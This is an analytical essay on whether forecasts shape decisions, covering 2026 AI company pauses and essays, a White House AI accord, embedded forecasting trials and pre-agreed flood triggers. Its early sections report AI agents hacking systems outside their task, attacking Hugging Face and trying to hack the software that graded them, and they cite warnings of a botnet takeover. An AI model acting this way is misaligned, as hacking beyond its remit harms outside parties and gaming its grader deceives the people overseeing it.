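The best evidence for that conclusion concerns OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the New York Times reported on 29 September that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the executives knew about the warnings before the harm occurred, but the company acted only afterward.

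But the warnings may have been complaints about particular security weaknesses rather than forecasts of how AI will develop. Hindsight also makes them look clearer than they were. After an accident, journalists look for the memo that predicted it and seldom count the memos that predicted accidents that never happened. An executive who had already received 19 equally alarming but mistaken warnings would have had some reason to hesitate over the twentieth.

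An incident can also get the credit for a decision that a forecast helped cause. Suppose a chief executive will pause training if they think the chance of a serious breach exceeds 50%, and their initial estimate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A convincing forecast triples the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%, so the company doesn't pause. A minor incident then triples them again to 9 to 4, or 69%, and the company pauses. An observer would credit only the incident, but without the forecast it would have raised the estimate only to 43%, and the company would not have paused.

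Alternatively, the incident may have influenced the company's decision without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. Suppose a pause would prevent a breach and cost half as much as one. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a breach exceeds 50%. After one public breach, a second might cost three times as much, because customers would leave and regulators would intervene. The threshold then falls to about 17%, so an executive who still puts the chance at 20% should now pause. A forecast that a breach is likely cannot have this effect, because it does not make the next breach more costly.

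Outsiders can't see which of these happened at OpenAI or Anthropic. Under the first account, forecasters' work helped make the pauses possible, while under the second it may have been irrelevant.

### Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei explained his reasoning at much greater length in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay that called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. The essay came after the summer pauses, so it cannot explain them, but it shows how one company leader combined forecasts with events.

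Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software grading them.

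Amodei had expected much of this earlier. In January he published a 38-page essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-scale damage. In a passage Lockwood quotes on his website, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own. Yet he then favoured starting with a law requiring companies to be open about their safety practices, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In November he proposed much stronger laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

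| Essay | What Amodei thought about progress | What he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AI might build its successor on its own within one to two years | Transparency laws as a first step |
| September 2026 | AI was starting to help build its successors, and progress had sped up sharply | Outside evaluators inside each company, then agreed limits on the pace of progress |
| November 2026 | AI was overtaking people in one field after another | Laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier |

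In his January essay, written before the events that he says changed his mind, Amodei already expected recursive self-improvement within a couple of years but did not call for slower progress, so that forecast alone had not persuaded him. By September he was calling for it, a change he attributes to the faster progress and the attack in the months between.

However, neither would have been as alarming without a forecast. Amodei concedes that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He worries about a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities, which he says could, within six to 12 months, be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The attack convinced him that agents might behave this way, and he relied on his expectations about progress to judge how dangerous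 that behaviour would soon be.

His warning may have been persuasive, but it is not strictly a forecast, because he gave no probability and said only what a swarm "could" do. If no such botnet appears by September 2027, he could fairly reply that the companies took precautions or that the ability existed but nobody used it.

Amodei also argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Someone who accepted his forecasts of danger then could have rejected a pause for that reason. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models give researchers plenty to study. His estimate of the benefit of slowing down has therefore changed, as well as his estimate of the risk.

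The obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic had a commercial motive. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. Alberto notes that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing, and that with two American companies so far ahead, a slowdown would not threaten the West's lead. A company near the front might also benefit from limits that kept its competitors from overtaking it. But a commercial motive could explain the essay's timing better than its argument, because Amodei had been warning about AI long before the share sale, and telling investors that the main product should improve more slowly is an odd way to attract them.

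### What the companies committed to

The essay sets out three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first. It promised to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. The second step, limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, would need help from governments, and the third would need an agreement with governments such as China's.

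A company could keep the commitment to closer inspection in full and still improve its models as fast as before, even though the argument was for slower progress. Evaluators might find problems that lead a company to slow down, and Amodei thinks nobody could verify an agreed slowdown without evaluators.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that AI companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. This is one of the clearest signs of influence in the field, because Altman named the essay's author and copied a specific commitment from it soon after publication. But he also said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI had therefore been considering the subject before the essay came out, probably because of the attack,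 and the essay seems to have given it a particular measure to adopt.

Altman may also have been responding to a competitor more than to an argument. Amodei writes in his November essay that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI had good reason to match a popular promise by its main rival whether or not it believed that a swarm could soon take over the internet.

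Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right", but made no matching promise in that post. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. It was easy for him to agree with the analysis because doing so did not bind xAI to anything.

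According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says they have not granted the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, the essay changed what the companies do, but by less than their announcements suggested.

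The attack and the faster progress explain why Amodei called for a slower pace in September, but much of what he asked for came from years of earlier analysis. The second Outlook India article describes the September plan as building on Anthropic's existing policies, which already required stronger safeguards as models became more capable and called for governments to be able to intervene when AI systems pose serious risks.

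### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
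- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord names no common auditor and sets no method of testing.

Basu presents the companies' promise as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The wording about hacking supports him, since the companies probably wouldn't have singled out that danger so plainly if their own agents hadn't been breaking into other people's systems. But the incidents don't explain why the government settled for a voluntary promise instead of a law.

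Politics better explains the AI industry pledge. According to a source familiar with the matter cited by Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, the idea came out of a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at the state dinner for President Xi Jinping the previous week. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026), Zuckerberg sat beside House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about principles the main companies could agree on, and circulated a draft before they met Trump.

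On this account, companies worried about regulation offered the president a milder alternative, and he accepted it. He had already said he did not want to stifle AI. The accord does leave room for future laws. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord's stated purpose is to give companies, customers and the public more confidence in AI. Companies may want public confidence for its own sake, but it is also useful to those hoping to avoid stricter rules.

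Forecasts and strategic analyses do much worse on the test. Amodei published his essay earlier the same month and signed the accord, and both documents call for outside evaluators. In November he wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps". But he had an interest in presenting it as progress towards his plan, and an auditor who checks a company's controls may have far less access than an evaluator working inside it. The accord also leaves out the essay's main demand, a slower pace.

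Earlier analysis probably supplied much of the accord's vocabulary. The drafters had only days between the dinner and the signing, so they had little time to devise new ideas. Outside testing and attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers had been standard in AI safety proposals for years, and companies could add them to a draft quickly. This is conceptual use, because years of analysis had made some safeguards familiar enough to include without argument. Forecasters and analysts may not be able to claim more influence than that, since the accord seems to have come about through incidents, lobbying and the seating at the dinner.

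Signing it did not slow the companies down that day. Basu reported that while the leaders met in Washington, OpenAI was launching products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. OpenAI's Altman also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

### The dialogue with China

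Four days before the accord, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. It said the next exchange would take place by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Amodei's third step was international coordination, and the agreement between Trump and Xi again followed his essay and concerned the same subject. But the two leaders' public statements give little reason to think he persuaded them. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. According to Alberto, China's state-run Global Times had attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.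 The essay is unlikely to have caused the agreement, since Trump rejected it and Chinese state media denounced it.

The summer's attacks are a more plausible cause of the incident channel. If agents from one country's company break into systems in the other, each government will want a quick way to find out whether the attack was deliberate. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the leaders were also negotiating over trade and military matters when they agreed to the channel, and a modest agreement on AI gave both of them something to announce. Any of these motives could have been enough, and neither government has said which one mattered.

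The channel fits Trump's wish to leave AI alone, because it doesn't require either country to slow down AI development. Amodei welcomed it in November while asking for much more. Forecasts have a clearer role in the dialogue than in the channel, since officials could compare what each country expects AI to do and how soon. The White House's description would allow this, but it doesn't commit either side to presenting a forecast or acting on one.

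## Trials of forecasters working with institutions

Many people who complain that forecasts go unused propose embedded forecasters, who work inside an institution, or under a standing arrangement with it, on the decisions its staff face. Czech ministries, an American state health department and a charity evaluator have tried versions of this. None of these trials had a control group, so the evidence is mostly reports from the organisers and host institutions.

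### How embedding is supposed to work

The table returns to the five links between a question and an action.

| Link | What embedding changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Staff describe a decision they face, and the forecaster turns it into a question | Staff ask about something interesting that they cannot act on |
| 2. Answer | The forecaster can ask staff what they mean and may see internal documents | The topic is so specialised that few people can forecast it |
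| 3. Delivery | The answer goes to the person who asked, before the decision | That person may not be the one who decides |
| 4. Belief | Staff can question the reasoning behind the number | Colleagues who took no part may distrust it |
| 5. Action | The answer already refers to the options under discussion | Money, politics or an earlier promise may settle the matter |

The argument for embedding forecasters in institutions is that it improves several links at once. If each of the five links has an independent 50% chance of holding, all five hold about 3% of the time. Making every answer a good one would perfect the second link, but would raise this only to 6%. Raising every link to 70% would raise it to 17%.

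### FORPOL and the Czech ministries

Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague, ran a 54-question forecasting tournament called FORPOL with Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023. According to the organisers' own account, *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* (2023), they developed almost all the questions with 16 public institutions and ministerial departments. Each partner chose its topics and attended a workshop to turn them into questions. An average of 72 people then forecast on a private, Czech-language part of Metaculus, and the organisers delivered 16 reports containing the probabilities and the reasons for them.

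The topics were ordinary government business. The education ministry asked about demand for teachers, the labour ministry about insolvency and foreclosures, and Slovakia's finance ministry about the European economy. An interim list of partners also included a charity that teaches women computing and the Pirate party's policy institute.

Czech Priorities chose its partners by approaching many officials individually. It avoided foreign policy and intelligence, partly to explore other uses and partly because it had better contacts in other areas with senior officials who might champion forecasting. Its partners were therefore probably more receptive than a typical ministry would be.

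With each partner, the organisers first held several meetings to find out what the partner needed and how it might use a forecast. Forecasters then spent about three weeks on two to four questions. Finally, the organisers delivered the report and arranged a meeting to plan what to do with it. They sometimes drafted emails for officials to send to colleagues with the results.

The organisers say a handful of partners had acted on the reports by September 2023, and describe two cases. In one, officials with too few staff were redesigning debt relief under heavy lobbying, in a country where about 6% of people were behind on their debts. In the other, Slovakia's finance ministry wanted probabilities for extreme economic scenarios to check its existing judgements. Other partners said they had used the forecasts in their policymaking, but the organisers had seen no evidence of it.

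Neither case shows that a decision changed. The organisers do not say which debt-relief option officials favoured before the report or chose after it. Slovakia's request concerned beliefs, and a forecast that matched the ministry's own estimate would have changed neither the estimate nor the policy, though it might have made officials more confident. In both cases, the hosts had helped write the questions and reportedly used the forecasts, probably to some benefit.

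A stronger example came before the tournament. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, forecasters at the think tank Czech Priorities quickly estimated how many refugees would arrive. Czech Priorities built scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals and used them in a joint study on integrating the refugees. Czech Priorities says several ministries drew on the study when designing housing, schooling and jobs programmes. Widely circulated estimates at the time were in the tens of thousands, but more than 430,000 people had come by the end of the year.

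The forecast was far from the prevailing view, was about right, and came with a study of what to do. It may have helped the ministries plan earlier, but they would probably have planned anyway, because they would soon have seen from the arrivals that the low estimates were wrong. Czech Priorities concluded that forecasters should put their numbers into analysis that officials have already commissioned.

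### What went wrong in FORPOL

The organisers concluded that finding officials eager to try forecasting was usually not the main obstacle. They found curiosity in unexpected places, including the state agency that funds research. But even among promising leads, only about a quarter completed the process. Agreeing to a workshop takes little effort, while months of cooperation compete with the rest of an official's job.

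Some of the losses came from the choice of questions. Officials often asked about the distant future, and the organisers had to manage the partnerships actively to keep nearly every question from becoming long-term. Other officials chose topics that were generally useful or that supported an argument they were already making, which seldom gave them a strong enough reason to act on the answer. The organisers also warned that officials who spend weeks developing a question and then have no immediate use for the answer may come to dislike forecasting.

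Forecasters lost interest too. The number active each week fell from about 160 to about 40 over six months. The questions most likely to affect policy often concerned one specific indicator and took so much research that many forecasters gave up. The organisers planned to use attractive short-term questions to find talent, and a separate standing group of more than 30 proven forecasters to answer officials quickly.

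Some subject experts refused to give probabilities, and some doubted that anyone could. Their involvement did little to increase the trust of the officials who had worked on the questions. Unexpectedly, having well-known experts' names on the report helped when those officials showed it to other departments, which had not seen how the forecasters reached their answers.

FORPOL is good evidence that outsiders can get ministries to supply questions and read the resulting forecasts, but weak evidence that the forecasts change decisions, as its organisers accept. They advise others not to expect large, measurable effects, because big policies depend on many pieces of evidence and much negotiation, while decisions traceable to a forecast tend to be small.

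### The Virginia Department of Health

The Virginia Department of Health partnered with Metaculus to run forecasting tournaments that would help guide COVID policies. State health officials had used computer models throughout the pandemic but found them weaker at predicting human behaviour, according to WTVR's *VDH launches online tournament with prize money to help guide COVID policies*. They hoped a crowd would do better. The first tournament opened in April 2021 and drew 14,937 forecasts from 224 people on 86 questions.

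The department's teams responsible for vaccines, testing and other parts of the response listed what they most needed to know. Metaculus suggested dozens of forecasting questions, the department ranked and edited them, and Metaculus settled the final wording. Officials therefore kept control of the subject without having to settle the wording, which Newport thinks forecasters spend too long on.

The forecasts were fairly accurate. *The Keep Virginia Safe Tournament 2021/22* (2022), which Nikos Bosse wrote for Metaculus, reports that the final median forecast was within 10% of the outcome on 19 of 30 numerical questions. The ranges that forecasters thought had a 50% chance of containing the right answer did contain it in 21 of 43 cases. On questions about when something would happen, none of the 13 events came later than forecast, and several came more than two weeks earlier, which would leave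 a department less time to prepare.

The forecasts also reached decision-makers. Staff brought them to planning meetings, showed them to local health departments, and on at least one critical occasion shared them with the governor. Staff sometimes had to restate the forecasts first, for example by turning probabilities for the month in which cases would peak into the chance that "the worst was behind us".

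The most specific claim that the forecasts were used concerns nurse staffing. As the Omicron variant approached, the department knew how many hospital beds it had and might need, but knew little about staffing. Metaculus says that forecasts of what Virginia's hospitals would pay travelling nurses helped to fill this gap and contributed to "key decisions on hospital and workforce flexibility", but it does not say what those decisions were. It also concedes that few of the tournament's questions were directly linked to a policy decision, even though officials had ranked them by usefulness.

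The host's account supports the same conclusion. *Foresight & Analytics*, a Virginia Department of Health page last updated in 2024, describes the Metaculus tournaments at some length but names no decision that they affected. It does credit modellers at the University of Virginia with work that was "instrumental" in the state's decision to pause alternative care facilities early in the pandemic, which saved a lot of money.

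This comparison is not quite fair to Metaculus, because the university started a year earlier, when the state had more large decisions to make and less information. But the care-facilities question also had a clear threshold. If existing hospitals could hold the expected number of patients, the state did not need the extra beds. Many of the tournament's questions, such as when population immunity would arrive, had no comparable number at which officials would act differently.

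A second tournament began in January 2023 with $20,000 in prizes and the stated aim, among others, of informing policy decisions. According to Metaculus' *Keep Virginia Safe II Update* (2023), the forecasts were already helping officials in March to plan for a delayed surge and for private distribution of vaccines. By 30 September officials had stopped consulting the forecasts, though the tournament continued. Metaculus gives no reason, but the end of the emergency may have been enough. The arrangement had lasted about two and a half years, and it ended even though the host was engaged, the staff were satisfied and the forecasts were accurate.

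### GiveWell

GiveWell, which recommends grants in global health, is an easier institution for forecasters to work with because its staff already think in probabilities. They made 660 forecasts about grants between 2021 and 2023. They reviewed the 198 whose outcomes were known and found them reasonably accurate, but slightly overconfident at both ends of the scale. For example, events that staff had rated 10–20% likely happened 25% of the time.

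The larger lesson in GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) was that it was hard to make the forecasting exercise useful. For instance, staff had forecast what their own cost-effectiveness estimate for a water programme would be by April 2023, but the date passed before they had enough data to update the estimate.

In late 2024 GiveWell put some of its questions on Metaculus and offered prizes for the most useful comments rather than the most accurate forecasts. Three researchers judged each comment for clarity, reasoning and impact without seeing who wrote it. GiveWell's reflections in *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series* are almost entirely about the arguments. The best comment explained how a study of free eyeglasses could be biased. Another pointed out that boiling and the seasons might affect measurements of chlorine in household water, factors GiveWell had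 not yet built into its work.

These comments gave researchers new considerations, which is a better-documented case of conceptual use than most. GiveWell does not name any grant that it changed as a result. The winning comments discussed questions about programmes and studies that GiveWell had already backed, so the comments could affect only later decisions.

In March 2025 GiveWell paid $72,000, half the bill, for six forecasts of American aid and global health funding from Good Judgment Inc., the superforecasters' firm. Open Philanthropy paid the other half. GiveWell wanted to know where other donors' funding would disappear. Along with the contract, it published its own forecast of a 20% chance that the work would change at least one grant decision by March 2026 (GiveWell 2025).

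Few buyers of forecasts have stated beforehand how likely they are to use them. GiveWell did, and it gave only a 20% chance that the forecasts would change a grant, although it was an unusually willing customer and had helped to write the questions. Counting only its own share of the cost and assuming that no more than one decision would change, GiveWell was paying about $360,000 for each changed decision it expected. On a $10 million grant, the change would have to improve the result by 3.6% to cover that cost, which seems achievable for an organisation that compares programmes by cost-effectiveness.

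The outcome entry was blank when GiveWell published the page in May 2025. GiveWell's own staff would have to judge whether a decision was "different", so the result would be less objective than the results of most forecasting questions, but still better evidence than a testimonial written afterwards.

### The Swift Centre's policy exercise

The Swift Centre tried to connect AI forecasts to decisions by writing the advice itself. Newport, its director, launched a competition in February 2026. His team supplied forecasts for the next 18 to 24 months, with reasons, on five subjects: how independently AI systems would act, AI's effect on British finance and IT jobs, a possible collapse in AI investment, autonomous weapons, and AI-assisted biological threats.

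Participants chose one forecast and wrote a short brief for a particular political leader. The briefs followed the format of the advice British officials give ministers, with up to three options, their costs and risks, and a recommendation. The Swift Centre received 29 submissions. Judges with experience in energy, national security, the military and AI policy graded them. The submissions Newport singled out included a plan for India to limit its exposure to a crash in AI chips and a proposed British doctrine on autonomous weapons.

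Newport defends the format by arguing that most writing on AI safety only identifies a problem and draws attention to it. An official must then bring it to a senior colleague, get permission to work on it, develop options and make a recommendation, and the idea may change or disappear at any of these stages. A finished brief skips most of them. He says he has had great success going straight to a brief, or even to draft legislation, but he gave no examples when he announced the results.

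It is unclear whether any of the 29 briefs reached a decision-maker. At the end of April, the Swift Centre was still planning to help the best authors deliver theirs. The judges' grades show that some participants could turn a probability into advice that experienced people respected. But no group wrote briefs without the forecasts, so we can't tell from the grades whether the probabilities improved the advice.

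FORPOL started with a problem that officials in Prague had named, whereas the Swift Centre picked the subjects itself and asked participants to find a leader who might care about them. The Swift Centre's approach gives newcomers useful practice, but it leaves to chance whether any leader is interested in the subject.

### Strategy staff inside AI institutions

The clearest public example of embedded AI strategy work is at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. AISI's job advertisement *Strategic Awareness* describes a team that builds scenarios, tracks developments towards artificial general intelligence, and presents the results to government decision-makers. In another recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, the institute says it has "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office.

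The recruitment notice describes a direct line to the prime minister's office, but such notices describe what an employer hopes to do. They don't show that anyone in that office changed a plan after using the line. The team also seems to work mainly with scenarios, so it may seldom produce probabilities that can be scored later.

Companies employ people for similar work. At a Chatham House event, the host introduced Simon Biggs of Anthropic as leading research on where AI might be in the near future, particularly whether it could automate tasks. Together with Anthropic's internal prediction market, this suggests that some of the company's forecasts are made close to its decision-makers, though what they do with those forecasts is not public.

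Other organisations train AI specialists who then move into government. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowship in 2025. Alumni of its programmes went that year to the US Senate, AISI and Google DeepMind, among other places, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*. This shows that alumni get jobs at such institutions, but not what effect they have there. GovAI could test whether the fellowship changes careers by comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. Testing whether it changes policy would require records from the host offices.

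### What embedding costs

A forecaster who depends on a host institution can lose some independence. The host chooses the questions and may avoid those whose answers would embarrass it, and a forecaster who wants the arrangement renewed has little reason to insist on them. FORPOL's partners sometimes chose topics that would support their existing arguments, which makes symbolic use more likely. Institutions can more easily ignore an outsider who publishes uninvited forecasts, but they also have less influence over that forecaster's work.

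Secrecy is a related problem, because decision-makers will show their real options only to someone who keeps them confidential, and outsiders then cannot check the forecasts. GiveWell published its questions and Virginia's were open to anyone, but neither was planning how to respond to a hostile state or a competitor's new model. An institution can reduce the problem by recording every forecast internally, having someone outside the team score them, and publishing the totals. Without such a record, decision-makers can gradually come to trust an embedded forecaster because they like the person, as can happen with any adviser.

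Several of these partnerships also depend on effective altruist funders. Open Philanthropy made three grants totaling $11.25 million for Metaculus' platform, the last dated April 2024 in Good Ventures' records. It also paid half of GiveWell's bill for superforecasts, and another effective altruist fund paid for FORPOL. If such funders lose interest, several partnerships could end at the same time, even if the hosts value them.

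Subsidies also make it hard to tell how much host institutions want forecasts, since a ministry that accepts them for free may not be willing to pay for them. A Czech state agency funded Czech Priorities' earlier tournament in 2021 and GiveWell spent its own money, which is some evidence of demand. Newport complains in *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* that funders backed platforms over work inside institutions. That complaint would be stronger if more institutions had paid for such work themselves.

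Good forecasters are less scarce than people who can make their forecasts useful to officials. In the 2021 tournament, 848 people registered, 534 passed a 90-minute training session, 238 finished all four rounds, and the organisers assembled an expert team of 60. A small country had produced a capable group within months. But someone then had to meet officials several times, find out what they were deciding, and tell them when a question was not worth asking. For AI policy, that person also needs to understand the technology. AISI has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who have this knowledge, though they may also bring some of their former employers' assumptions.

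Embedding forecasters seems worth the expense when a decision is large and still open, and some plausible forecast would probably change it. The expense is harder to justify for general awareness of AI, which officials can get from published forecasts almost free. The trials support embedding as a way to collect officials' questions and get answers to them, but give much less reason to expect that the answers will change decisions.

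### Forecasts from AI systems

AI systems are now roughly as accurate as skilled forecasters on some questions, and they could reduce several of these problems. A ministry could run a system on its own computers and let it read draft budgets and legal advice that outside forecasters aren't allowed to see. Researchers training language models to forecast found that giving them relevant news articles improved their predictions considerably, even when the articles were published at least a month before the question was resolved. Internal papers might help more, but nobody in these trials tested that.

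An AI system could also answer officials' question during the first meeting, so they would learn at once if the question was useless. That might prevent some of the frustration the Czech organisers feared.

Software can also write the questions. One automated system started with 2,500 texts, links and topics and produced 14,073 fully worded questions, of which 1,499 remained after checks for quality and duplication. The checks covered matters such as ambiguity, difficulty and whether the answer could be determined, but not whether an official was about to make a decision that depended on the answer. The system had no access to that information.

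The trials give reasons to doubt that the supply of forecasts was the main constraint. FORPOL's sponsor paid for the forecasts, but three-quarters of promising leads still dropped out. Virginia's forecasters updated their answers continuously, so officials could get a current number at any time, but few of the questions were directly linked to a decision. The economist Robin Hanson met the same problem long before language models. He wrote in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) that when he offered companies internal prediction markets, they usually accepted that the forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but usually weren't interested.

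Most foresight professionals already use AI, but mainly for research and analysis. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), based on a global survey of these professionals, lists reliability and transparency among their concerns. Funders have so far paid more attention to whether AI forecasts are accurate than to how people use them. Open Philanthropy records a grant of $532,400 for tournaments comparing language models with human forecasters. Such tournaments measure accuracy but don't observe anyone using the forecasts.

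Cheap AI forecasts could also make misuse easier. An official who opposes a testing rule could ask an AI system about the risk in five different wordings, get answers of 35%, 42%, 48%, 55% and 61%, and put only the 35% in the briefing. Doing the same with human forecasters would take five contracts. A ministry could guard against this by logging every query and showing the minister the full range of answers. The log would also let the ministry score the answers later without publishing them.

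Forecasts about AI raise a further difficulty because the most capable forecasting systems are likely to run on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose businesses depend on how governments regulate AI. A minister deciding whether to restrict those companies would be relying on a product that one of them built. The minister's opponents could say that the company had interfered with the forecast even if it hadn't, so the ministry would want at least one competent forecast from another source.

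## Actions agreed in advance

Even when an embedded forecaster answers the right question well, the minister still has to decide what to do, often in a hurry. A pre-agreed trigger is a rule that a stated forecast or measurement will lead to a stated action, so the decision is made beforehand. Aid agencies use such rules to pay people before floods, and AI companies have written similar ones into their safety policies.

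### The parts of a trigger

A trigger consists of a threshold, an action, and money or authority set aside to carry it out. For example, a government could decide that the regulator will require outside testing of new models if a chosen panel puts the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack within a year above 20%. Parliament would grant the powers and fund the staff beforehand.

Each part removes a different delay. Because the threshold is fixed in advance, officials do not have to argue about whether 20% is high enough to act on. Because the action is already agreed, they do not need weeks to draft options, and with the money and powers in place, they do not have to wait for a budget or a vote. In disaster relief this last delay can be the longest. Lydia Poole of the Centre for Disaster Protection, which helped to evaluate the flood payments described below, writes that aid usually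 follows a crisis and depends on formal appeals, which politics can slow down.

A trigger also removes the need to persuade officials with each new forecast, although they must trust the forecasting method when they write the rule.

### The Bangladesh flood payments

The best-tested example comes from the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh, where the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, ran a pilot in July 2020. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, describe a trigger with two stages:

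1. On 4 July, with about ten days' warning, models gave a chance of more than 50% that the river's flow would stay above its one-in-five-year level for three days. Staff began phoning households to check their details.
2. On 11 July, the five-day forecast put the water more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level. This committed the agency to paying.

Between 14 and 30 July the agency sent 23,434 poor households 4,500 taka each, about two weeks' spending on food. More than half received it on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the main measuring station. In the severe flood of 2019, cash from the same UN emergency fund arrived about 100 days after the peak. This is one of the clearest cases of instrumental use, because the 2019 response gives a fair idea of what would have happened without the trigger, and the rule leaves no doubt that the forecast triggered the payments.

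The agency had no time to randomise the payments to test whether they helped. It also had time to contract only one of 16 mobile payment companies, bKash. Households on the same aid lists without a working bKash account received nothing, so the researchers used them as a comparison group. Interviewers phoned 6,803 paid households and 2,235 comparison households 10 to 12 weeks later. The last row of the table comes from a smaller survey after five months, in which 1,441 households recalled the flood.

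| Outcome | Comparison group | Difference in the paid group |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare | 53% | +5.7 points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +3.9 points |
| Bought food before the peak | 38% | +4.1 points |
| Children ate three meals on the day before the interview | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.03 | +0.38 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | −18 points |

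By the five-month survey, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, but adults in the paid group were eating better.

The two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. Paid households were slightly better educated, and nobody had recorded incomes or possessions before the flood. A larger gap is that the comparison group received no money, so the study can't show that the same sum would have done less good a week after the flood. Pople and colleagues found signs that each extra day of warning helped, but these were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. They also could not separate the effect of the cash from that of the warning that came with it. The warning may have mattered, because only 60% of the comparison group reported any early warning.

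### Why floods suit this method

Severe floods happen often enough on the Jamuna for forecasters to test their methods. The first threshold was a flow the river reaches about once in five years, and forecasters can also compare their predictions with the water level every day. Pople and colleagues attribute the accuracy of these forecasts to favourable geography and decades of investment.

The action was also cheap. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP’s anticipatory cash transfers* puts each payment at $53, or about $1.2 million in total for the 23,434 households, excluding running costs. If the flood had not come, the money would still have gone to very poor people.

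The cost of a false alarm determines how sure a forecaster needs to be. Suppose a sum of aid is worth 1.5 if it arrives before a flood, 1 if the agency keeps it for later, and 0.8 if the agency pays it out and no flood comes. Paying early gains 0.5 when there is a flood and loses 0.2 when there isn't, so it is worthwhile if

p × 0.5 > (1 − p) × 0.2

where p is the probability of a flood. This holds when p is above 29%. If a false alarm wasted the whole sum, p would have to exceed 67%.

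Pausing work on a leading AI model is much more expensive than acting on a flood forecast, and a company could lose its lead because of a false alarm. The harm prevented may also be far greater, which would lower the probability needed to justify a pause. But forecasters of AI catastrophes have nothing like the daily river level to check their forecasts against, so a company has much less reason to trust them to tell one low probability from another.

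### Thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

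Most of the thresholds depend on what a model can already do, as measured by tests and expert assessments, rather than on a forecast. OpenAI (2023) described its first Preparedness Framework as a way to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks", but its main thresholds describe abilities. In the cyber category, for example, a model is rated "High", the level below "Critical", if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws.

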